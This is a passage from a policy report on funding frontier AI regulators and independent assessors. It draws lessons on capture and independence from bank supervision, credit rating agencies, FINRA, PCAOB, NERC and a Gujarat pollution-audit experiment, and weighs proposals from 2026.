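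In 2005 WaMu moved from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards riskier loans. The following year it estimated that it could earn more than ten times as much on a subprime loan to a borrower with a poor credit record as on a government-backed loan. Borrowers stated their income without evidence on about 90% of its home equity loans. By 2007 it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers.

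OTS examiners saw much of this. They spent 17,825 hours on the 2003 examination and more than 31,000 on each of the two that began in 2007. Over six years they sent WaMu 545 findings. Yet the OTS rated WaMu 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 every year from 2001 to 2007, meaning it considered the bank "fundamentally sound".

The OTS clearly monitored its largest payer, but its managers were lenient when deciding what to do about the problems their examiners had found. An AI regulator could fail in the same way, by testing a model thoroughly and then not acting on the results.

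The OTS took no enforcement action over WaMu's financial safety until 2008, after heavy losses had begun. It lowered WaMu's rating to 3 in February and in March accepted a board resolution that dealt only with short-term access to cash. A stronger but still informal agreement followed on September 7. The OTS lowered the rating to 4 on September 18 and closed the bank a week later, after depositors had withdrawn a net $16.7 billion in eight days. JPMorgan Chase bought WaMu at no cost to the deposit insurance fund.

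The agency's director, John Reich, seems to have thought of WaMu partly as a client. He called its chief executive "my largest constituent" in a 2007 email about a lunch with him, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Reich told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the word was a habit from his years working in Congress. In July 2008 he wrote to the executive to explain why the stronger agreement was necessary, apologised twice for using email, and said he would have preferred the milder option. The OTS took another two months to impose the agreement.

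The official investigations treated fees as a minor or possible cause. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General blamed WaMu's management for the failure, and concluded that the OTS should have lowered the rating and taken formal action sooner. None of their three recommendations concerned how the OTS was funded. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed a culture of deference, senior officials who didn't support their examiners, and a habit of excusing risks while they were profitable. It added that conflicts of interest may have made the OTS less willing to act. Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said that WaMu's fees may have been part of the explanation.

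WaMu's profits are a strong alternative explanation for its regulator's leniency. The bank's lead examiner wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not suffered serious losses. An official with no interest in fees could have made the same mistake.

The FDIC also took money from WaMu, which paid it $51 million in deposit insurance premiums between 2003 and 2008. But WaMu would have owed premiums under any charter that carried federal deposit insurance, so it couldn't avoid them by changing supervisor. The FDIC asked to take part in examinations and pressed for a lower rating in 2008, and the OTS resisted both. This fits the idea that a firm's ability to leave matters more than the payment. However, the FDIC had another strong reason to be strict, because its insurance fund held about $45 billion and WaMu had $188 billion in deposits.

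### What happened after the agency closed

Congress abolished the OTS in July 2011 and transferred its powers mainly to the OCC and the FDIC. By then it had a reputation for regulatory capture. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarised the Senate investigators' view that the agency had long promoted the interests of the firms it oversaw.

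The closure also let economists test whether the supervisor had been the problem. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, compared former OTS thrifts with other banks whose supervisor hadn't changed. After the transfer, the thrifts recognised more of their loan losses. Their new supervisors' formal agreements more often required better risk systems or a review of senior managers' qualifications, and more directors and executives left.

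Under stricter supervision, thrifts formerly overseen by the OTS as a group increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% relative to other banks in the same county and year. The increase came from thrifts with plenty of capital, while those with below-average capital cut their lending.

The OCC is also funded by charges on the banks it supervises, so industry funding doesn't always make a supervisor lenient. The OCC had a broader group of payers than the OTS, but it also had different managers and habits, and we can't tell from the OTS's closure which of these differences mattered. Congress was also reacting to a crisis, so officials at the new agencies had strong reasons to avoid looking lenient.

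### Two examiners for the same bank

A simple comparison of strict and lenient supervisors is misleading if weak banks seek out the lenient ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying banks whose examiners were assigned by rule. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners took turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, so the economists could compare the ratings each gave the same bank.

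A study of bank examinations from 1996 to 2010 found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap seems to have mattered, because banks whose past ratings showed a gap one standard deviation wider were 40% more likely to end up in severe distress.

Fees are one possible reason for the state supervisors' leniency, since state departments charge banks for supervision and the two federal agencies in the study don't charge for examinations. The economists didn't have figures for what each bank paid, so they used size as a substitute, because state charges rise with a bank's assets. They found that state leniency was about 30% greater for a bank one standard deviation larger. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily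 afford to change supervisor, which could also explain the leniency.

Other explanations had more support. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50%, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard. The economists found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. States where more examiners later moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because their staff were better.

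The study also provides little evidence about dependence on one giant payer, because most of its banks were small. Their average assets in 1996 were $95 million or $160 million, depending on the type of bank. Losing one of them would hardly have affected a state's budget.

*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) studies the fees themselves, which can test the role of money more directly. The main difficulty is separating the effect of a bank's fee from that of its size, since the two usually rise together. One solution is to compare banks just above and just below a point where the charge per dollar of assets changes abruptly. These banks should be similar, but the supervisor gains different amounts of income as they grow. If the supervisor treated them differently, fees would be a much more likely cause.

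Supervisors that don't depend on examination fees can also fail. Tarullo (2026) recalls that almost everyone blamed bank supervision for a considerable part of the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. These banks' main federal supervisors were the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, neither of which depends on such fees.

The banking evidence shows that supervisors apply the same rules differently and that leniency can be harmful. The evidence that fees cause the leniency is weaker, but it is enough to justify ensuring that no single payer can take its money elsewhere.

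### If the largest developer leaves

A frontier AI regulator would rely far more on its largest payers than the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did. In the levy example, Firm A earns $60 billion of the industry's $100 billion in revenue. Under a 0.1% levy on revenue, it would provide 60% of the regulator's income, at least four times the share of the OTS's income that Washington Mutual provided.

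If Firm A leaves, the levy falls from $100 million to $40 million. If the regulator's fixed costs are $70 million, as in the review-fee example, it couldn't pay for its staff and facilities, let alone testing. Officials would know this when ruling on Firm A's models.

Under apportionment the regulator still collects $100 million, but from firms with a combined revenue of only $40 billion. Each remaining firm's bill rises to 2.5 times its previous level. Firm B's goes from $30 million to $75 million, Firm C's from $8 million to $20 million, and Firm D's from $2 million to $5 million. Even if Firm A's departure saved the regulator $15 million in testing, the other bills would more than double.

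The levy base affects how exposed the regulator is. The table assumes that the levy raises $100 million before Firm A leaves.

| Base | Firm A's share | Income left under fixed charges | Rise in other bills under apportionment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60% | $40 million | 2.5 times |
| Half revenue, half computing | 50% | $50 million | 2 times |
| Computing spend | 40% | $60 million | 1.67 times |
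| Equal shares | 25% | $75 million | 1.33 times |

Equal shares offer the most protection, but they put a heavy burden on Firm D, the recent entrant. A base that includes computing is a reasonable compromise if the legislature is worried about one dominant payer.

Apportionment protects the regulator's budget, but it can turn the other firms into Firm A's allies. If Firm A could escape the levy by moving its headquarters while keeping its customers, Firm B would owe another $45 million and face a rival with lower costs, so it would have good reason to ask officials not to upset Firm A. If Firm A had to give up its customers to leave, Firm B might welcome the departure, because the customers it could win would probably be worth far more than $45 million.

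### Why coverage matters more than the collector

Having the tax office collect the money, as is often suggested, would mean the regulator never bills a company it oversees, but it wouldn't stop Firm A from leaving. If the law covered only companies headquartered in the country, Firm A could move abroad and the tax office would collect nothing from it.

A law that covers every developer serving customers in the country is much harder to avoid. If Firm A earns a quarter of its revenue there, or $15 billion a year, it would have to give up all of those sales to avoid a $60 million levy. New York's levy works roughly this way, since a developer can't avoid it just by building its models elsewhere.

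The levy itself would rarely drive a company out of the country, but a ruling might, especially one that stopped it from training its next model. A developer can move its training abroad more easily than it can replace its customers, so a levy should be charged on domestic sales. Firm A would then keep paying even if it moved its laboratory over a decision it disliked. The regulator would keep its funding, although it might lose the power to inspect the training.

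A small country or a single state has less protection. If only 0.5% of Firm A's revenue came from there, the firm would give up $300 million by leaving to avoid an unwelcome rule, and it could recover some of that by winning customers elsewhere. Governments could reduce the risk by adopting similar rules, so that a developer would gain little by moving between them.

Legislators should also avoid giving developers a choice of supervisor. A law that let them register with either a state or a federal agency, each funded by its own registrants, would recreate the incentives that banks had. Dividing each agency's costs among its registrants would make the competition between agencies worse, because when one developer left, the others' bills would rise and they would have more reason to leave too.

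Voluntary review gives a developer even more leverage because, instead of leaving, it can quietly stop submitting models and keep selling. In the review-fee example, each of 20 reviews brings in $5 million and adds $1.5 million to costs. If a developer that usually submits eight models a year stops, the agency loses $40 million in fees and saves $12 million, leaving a gap of $28 million. It also loses access to the developer's models. Public money is therefore a safer way to fund voluntary tests than fees.

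### Dependence without payment

A serious objection to these concerns about levies is that a regulator with no industry funding and too little public funding may have to ask developers for information, computing and staff. A company can withdraw this help at any time, which can give it more leverage than a levy would.

Suppose a publicly funded agency has a budget of $10 million, and one developer gives it free computing and access to models worth another $5 million. The gift makes up a third of the agency's resources. It is much smaller than Firm A's $60 million levy, but the donor can withdraw it at any time, while Firm A can avoid the levy only by giving up its customers in the country. The gift also might not appear in the agency's accounts, so legislators might not know that the agency depends on it.

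WaMu also had this kind of influence over the OTS. The agency kept its own record of whether other thrifts had fixed the problems examiners found, but for WaMu it relied on the bank's system. In 2006 that system stopped marking repeat findings, which made recurring problems harder to see. The inspectors general later couldn't use it to establish what had happened to many of the findings.

When federal agencies were preparing stricter guidance on risky mortgages, OTS officials also used WaMu's figures in the policy debate to show how much business the bank would lose, according to Levin. The figures may have been accurate, but WaMu had an interest in which ones officials saw. An AI regulator that relied on developers' estimates of the cost of a safety rule would face the same problem.

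The FDIC's experience with WaMu shows that a lack of information can weaken even a determined supervisor. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank was high-risk before its staff could examine the bank's records on site, but it needed those records to judge the risk. The inspectors general called this logic "circular". An AI regulator would face the same problem if the law let it demand internal test results only after it had proved that a model was dangerous.

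Public funding can reduce this dependence if it pays for expertise. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) studied how Federal Reserve supervisors divided their working hours among banks. It found that supervision significantly affected banks' risk, and that supervisors' resources were tight around the financial crisis. But the number of staff may matter less than their skill. In the rotation study, a state's leniency was not clearly related to its number of examiners per bank.

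Regulators can acquire skills quickly by hiring from industry, but this creates personal ties. *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2023) found that nearly one in three US banks had a director who had worked for or advised a bank regulator, and that those banks took more risk at the public's expense. The researchers thought that familiarity had biased the supervisors, and did not see the results as evidence of an exchange of favours. The rotation study tested a different pattern, job-seeking, so both results could be right. A developer that lends engineers to a regulator could create similar ties while still paying them.

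The objection is therefore a strong argument against underfunding but a weaker one for levies. The OTS had hundreds of millions of dollars from industry and still let its largest payer keep the records. Whoever funds it, an AI regulator needs a legal right of access to developers' models and test results, and staff who can check them. It should also buy its own computing where it can. When it has to accept free help, it should publish the donor's name and the help's estimated value, so legislators can see what they would have to replace.

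## Industry-funded bodies and assessors paid by developers

Several of the best-known American proposals of 2026 would put a private organisation, funded by AI developers, between the companies and the government. In some, developers would share the cost of a self-regulatory organisation that wrote and enforced the industry's rules. In others, each developer would choose and pay its own assessor. This gives a developer much more control over the money than owing a compulsory share of a common budget does, and the evidence against it is also much stronger.

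### Three bodies that industry already funds

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names several private regulators as precedents for AI. Three of them differ in how they raise money and get it approved.

| Body | Who pays most of the cost | Who approves the budget | Who sits on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (brokers) | The brokerage firms it oversees | Its own board | Public members, who outnumber those from industry |
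| PCAOB (company auditors) | The companies whose accounts the auditors check | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Five full-time members chosen by the Commission, at most two of them accountants |
| NERC (the electricity grid) | Utilities, by the amount of electricity they deliver | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Trustees with no financial ties to the industry |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms on a budget of $1.3 billion, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Most of its income comes from a yearly charge on each firm's revenue, a small charge on trades, and fees for registering staff. FINRA files fee increases with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can suspend them. But the SEC doesn't vote on FINRA's total budget, so FINRA has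 more financial freedom than most public regulators.

A brokerage firm can't trade for the public without joining FINRA, so it can't threaten to take its fees elsewhere. Critics still say FINRA goes easy on its members. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, thought its fines were too low. Bennett said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, studied FINRA's power to warn investors by labelling a risky firm "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, though SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

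These complaints are evidence of leniency, but they don't show that the fees caused it. FINRA's members also sit on its board, hire its former staff and know more than it does about their own business.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government control. A private AI regulator that tried to block a dangerous model could face the same objection. A review that takes months is tolerable before a brokerage firm is expelled, but much less so when a developer plans to release the model next week.

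### Charging the auditors' clients

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The audit firms pay it only small fees. Most of the money comes from the audited companies, in proportion to their market value, and brokers pay a smaller part. The SEC approves the budget each year, and the PCAOB divides it among the payers. The 2025 budget was $399.7 million.

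Collecting the money is easy, because an auditor may not sign off on a company's accounts while the company's share is overdue. A company that can't publish audited accounts is soon in serious trouble with its investors. New York's AI law has no comparable way to make a developer pay.

The PCAOB is willing to criticise the firms it inspects. It found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits, since inspectors often pick the riskiest ones. The PCAOB's worst scandal had little to do with who funded it. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used leaked lists to find out which of its audits the inspectors would examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

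Politicians have been a bigger threat to the PCAOB than the companies that fund it. The SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will since a 2010 Supreme Court decision. It replaced the entire board in 2017, removed the chair in 2021, and pressed another chair to resign in July 2025. That spring, the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9%. Industry funding gave the PCAOB very little protection because the SEC decides how much the companies must pay.

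### Rules that the industry votes on

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding rules to prevent power grid failures. A utility that delivers 2% of the electricity pays about 2% of NERC's costs and usually passes the charge on to its customers. Electricity delivered is a good base for a levy because utilities already meter it and can't easily move it to another company. AI has no equally reliable measure. Developers count the tokens their models process, but a token from a small model costs far less to produce, and usually poses far less risk, than one from the most capable model.

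NERC's trustees are independent, but industry representatives vote on most draft rules, which can make the process very slow. In February 2011, cold weather shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest. Federal and NERC staff recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance in response. Ten years later, a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. The first binding rule on cold weather took effect in April 2023.

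NERC has attracted less political hostility than the PCAOB, but its trustees have begun to lose patience with the voting. In August 2024, they used special powers for the first time to speed up a rule on wind, solar and battery plants that industry voters had rejected. An AI body would need a similar power from the start, because a twelve-year wait would cover many generations of models.

### What the 2026 proposals say about money

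Thomas's article would have Congress create a supervising agency and require the largest AI developers to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which most of the leading developers already belong. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and members' fees would fund the organisation's work without a yearly appropriation. Elsewhere, Thomas prefers to charge the companies that supply computing. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could later suspend them.

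Thomas sees mandatory membership as the main advantage. Developers say competition keeps them from being more careful than their rivals, and a common rule would remove that excuse. He also argues that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that a formal process with public comment would be an improvement. This is a fair point about influence over rules, but it is less reassuring about budgets. He expects the body to have perhaps a dozen members, so losing the support of one would matter far more than it does to FINRA.

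In a paper published in June, Google calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and the staff would earn market salaries. Google doesn't explain how members would divide the cost or who would approve the total.

FARO's budget would also cover only part of the oversight. Developers would hire independent auditors to check each year whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. A company could respond to the findings and propose corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. The public would therefore be unable to tell whether an auditor was rigorous, though some secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that attackers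 could exploit.

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded by leading developers, that would test frontier models. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that the plan needed independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for becoming mandatory.

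Bengio's objection also applies to funding. If testing and payment are both voluntary, a developer that dislikes a result can stop testing or stop paying. An industry-funded body would be safest if Congress made payment compulsory from the start, even if it phased in the testing.

A few days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. It would create an independent AI body that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The report, carried by Claims Journal, said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that it was unclear how the body would get its money.

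| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would supervise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (April) | AI developers, through fees | A new federal agency | Fee rates |
| Google's FARO (June) | Industry, with developers also hiring auditors | An existing federal department | How to divide the cost, and who approves it |
| Hassabis (July) | Leading developers | The federal government | When payment and testing become compulsory |
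| Treasury plan (July) | Undecided | The SEC | Almost everything about funding |

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled over the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By early December there was no public sign that an order had been signed. An order would have had limited value because a president can't impose a levy on developers without Congress. In September President Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with six companies, but it doesn't create a regulator.

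### Industry money for tools, other money for rules

Supporters of industry funding usually argue that it helps regulators hire scarce experts quickly. Government pay scales can't match what AI companies offer, and the three-year freeze in CAISI's budget shows how slowly Congress responds. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture.

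Steele (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, arguing that self-regulatory bodies should have a narrow role and public authorities the main responsibility. This fits the history of FINRA and NERC, which both rely on a government agency to step in when the industry won't act.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, look for a compromise by dividing the work according to who can safely pay for it. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, they distinguish three functions:

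- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for these.
- Shared testing tools let different evaluators run the same tests and compare results. Industry should pay for these, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which maintains common benchmarks.
- Evaluations apply the specifications to a particular model. Institutions with a record of public service should carry these out, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group.

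Under the proposal, a developer would also commit, in a single agreement, to several years of funding and to letting evaluators examine its models, including those it uses only internally. A company would find it harder to withdraw quietly from such an agreement than to cut off access to one model.

This is the most careful of the 2026 proposals on funding, but its boundary between tools and specifications is hard to maintain. Suppose developers pay for a shared test of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Whoever builds the test must choose the tasks, the time limit and the number of attempts. If the test stops each attempt too early, a dangerous model may look harmless and so meet even a strict specification that relies on the test. The body that writes the specifications therefore needs enough public money to check the tools as well.

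Board composition alone can't solve this. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from public priorities. For example, a director may join from a university and later hope to work for a developer. As of October, Nguyen still said that self-regulation of AI could be effective, but only if the government and other interested groups took part (Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*).

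### Assessors hired by the developer

Lawmakers have moved faster on private assessors than on a national self-regulatory body. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws passed and proposed by November 2026. An independent verification organisation is a government-licensed private assessor that judges whether an AI system meets set requirements.

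California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets assessors apply for official recognition if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state selects up to five verifiers. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by a verifier licensed through the Commerce Department. The bill's fees would cover only registration, so developers would presumably pay the verifiers directly.

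Voluntary verification leaves the developer with the most control. Under California's law, a developer can decide whether to have an assessment and which recognised organisation to approach. A compulsory audit is an improvement because the developer cannot decline it, but a developer that can still pick the auditor can avoid the strictest one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, also relies on assessors that developers hire. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

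On December 3, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Their board committees aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that negotiated these dates, ran the SEC when it replaced the PCAOB's whole board. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

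The accord resembles a financial audit but lacks most of the rules behind one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a developer's safety controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favor accredited firms, but her criticism is right. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from within the trade, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

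### Free access and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluations today usually happen because a developer either invites them or commissions and pays for them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. In both cases, the developer sets the terms. Evaluators have complained of limited access to models and very short deadlines.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a policy of not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and computing credits. OpenAI paid for the credits that METR used in one inquiry. Credits are better than a fee because METR's staff don't depend on OpenAI for their salaries, but OpenAI could still limit an inquiry by limiting the credits.

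In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with "employee-like" privileges. This should improve evaluators' access and let them raise problems during development, before the company announces a release date. But Kalkar and colleagues report early tensions over what these evaluators may publish. Evaluators who work in the developer's office and need its permission to publish may lack independence, even if they are well informed.

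Anthropic has also worked with Accenture, a consulting company, to set up a full evaluation service. Accenture sells other businesses advice on using Anthropic's models. An assessor in this position may worry more about losing its wider relationship with the developer than about losing the assessment fee. After Enron, Congress banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and AI verification needs a similar ban.

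There is an economic case for making developers buy oversight from private firms. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. (Clark works at Anthropic.) Developers would have to buy services from one of these regulators, and competition would encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods. The government would audit the regulators to stop them from competing by being lenient.

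That safeguard works best where failures are common enough to count. If a private regulator oversees how banks detect fraud, officials can compare fraud at its clients with fraud elsewhere. They can't compare AI verifiers by counting catastrophes, which they hope will never happen, so a lenient verifier and a strict one could have identical records for years. Thomas makes the related objection that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether the private regulators' results are valid, which would duplicate much of the work.

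### How issuers came to pay for credit ratings

Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest analogy to developers funding their own evaluators. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began to charge the companies and governments that issue the bonds. These issuers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply.

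Rating agencies began charging issuers at different times, which allowed researchers to compare them. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or were of lower quality, where an agency had more to gain by being generous.

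This is better evidence about the effect of payment than anything from the drug or banking programmes, because the source of the money changed while the bonds stayed the same. It doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before.

The agencies' generous ratings did much more damage in the 2000s, when banks were bundling thousands of home loans into complicated securities. A few banks arranged most of these deals, and each could show a proposed security to several agencies and hire the one with the most favorable view. The agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

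Payment by issuers was only one reason the ratings failed. The agencies also assumed in their models that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, and investors who paid for their own analysis made the same mistake. But the market for AI assessments has the features that made payment by issuers dangerous: a handful of large customers, a product that outsiders can't easily check, and customers that can see which assessors are lenient before choosing one.

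### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution. It certified the auditors and limited how long one could serve the same plant, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for the new arrangement, leaving the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes over two years:

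1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without warning the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. If every plant they reported was in fact over the limit, the auditors missed nearly nine out of ten violators.

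Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Pollution from the plants also fell by a moderate 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the plants that had polluted most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as state policy.

The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package of changes but much weaker evidence for any one of them, because the plants got them all together. Random assignment without repeat measurements, for example, might have produced lazy auditors in place of biased ones, since an auditor who gets a fixed fee and is never checked earns the most by doing the least work. The experiment also shows that certification and a limit on years of service, the sort of rules AI laws tend to contain, can fail badly when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

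Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. A second engineer testing the same chimney can expect a similar reading, but two competent teams testing the same model might reach different conclusions because one found a better way to prompt it. Repeat tests would still catch an assessor who skipped the work or invented results, but officials would have to be careful not to punish honest disagreement.

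### A central fund for verifiers

In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues propose a central fund for AI that would create the same separation between the company that pays and the organisation that evaluates. The fund is meant to make verifiers financially independent of the companies they assess without burdening taxpayers. An intermediary would collect the money, allocate it, select qualified verifiers and pay them.

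An AI fund would be a permanent institution, whereas the Gujarat trial lasted two years. The Gujarat researchers worked with a regulator that already knew which plants to audit and had already certified a pool of auditors. An AI fund would need rules for who counts as a verifier, which systems need verification, and when to repeat it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body designate verifiers and check that they stay qualified. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined. Each updated model would then need a new review, so the fund's costs would rise with the pace of updates.

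The paper also covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. An employer that screens job applicants with a model may need verification of that use even if the developer has already had the model assessed. Including these organisations would give the fund more potential payers than a levy on frontier developers, and make it less dependent on the largest. But it would also turn a small fund for a few difficult assessments into a large one for thousands of routine ones, and frontier work could have to compete with the routine assessments for money.

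Suppose the four developers from the earlier examples need 20 assessments a year at $2 million each, and officials repeat part of the testing in four of those assessments at $1 million each. The fund then needs $44 million a year. If it charges by revenue, Firm A, the market leader, pays $26.4 million and Firm D, the recent entrant, pays $880,000. If it instead charges $2.2 million per assessment and Firm A needs eight, Firm A pays $17.6 million.

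The risk of corrupting an assessor comes from letting the developer choose who gets paid and withhold payment next time, rather than from the payment itself. A fund can therefore charge developers either a user fee or a levy, as long as the developer has no say over which verifier it gets, what the verifier earns, or when the assessment ends.

A fund would not guarantee verifiers access to developers' systems. Gujarat's auditors could see the chimney, but an AI verifier can examine only what the developer lets it reach, unless the law requires more access. Random assignment also needs enough qualified verifiers. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks and one of them advises the developer, the fund would have to choose between the other two, and the developer could get to know both very well. The fund could pay to train more assessors, though that would take several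 years.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system, in which a board would assign rating agencies to complex securities so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

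## Combining public money, levies and reserves

An AI regulator needs dependable income, whether it does its own testing or pays outside assessors. Appropriations stop when Congress misses a deadline, review fees fall when developers submit fewer models, and a levy can shrink if its largest payer leaves. These problems rarely happen at the same time, so a regulator with several sources of money is less likely to lose most of its income at once.

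The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, combines fees with a contribution from the EU budget. Fees supplied about 89% of its money in 2023, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Medicines Agency*. *Regulation (EU) 2024/568 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the agency's current fee rules, which took effect in January 2025. The EMA charges a fee for each evaluation and yearly fees for continuing work such as safety monitoring.

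The European Medicines Agency (EMA) charges €865,200 for an application for a drug with a new active ingredient, of which €534,800 goes to the national regulators whose experts assess it. The EMA normally owes those regulators the full amount even when it reduces the company's fee. It also can't charge a government or EU institution that asks for an assessment. Even an agency funded mostly by fees therefore needs some other income to cover these costs.

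Having two funding sources helps much less if one event can stop both. The FDA receives money from taxpayers and drug companies, but it needs the same yearly vote in Congress to use either.

### An operating reserve

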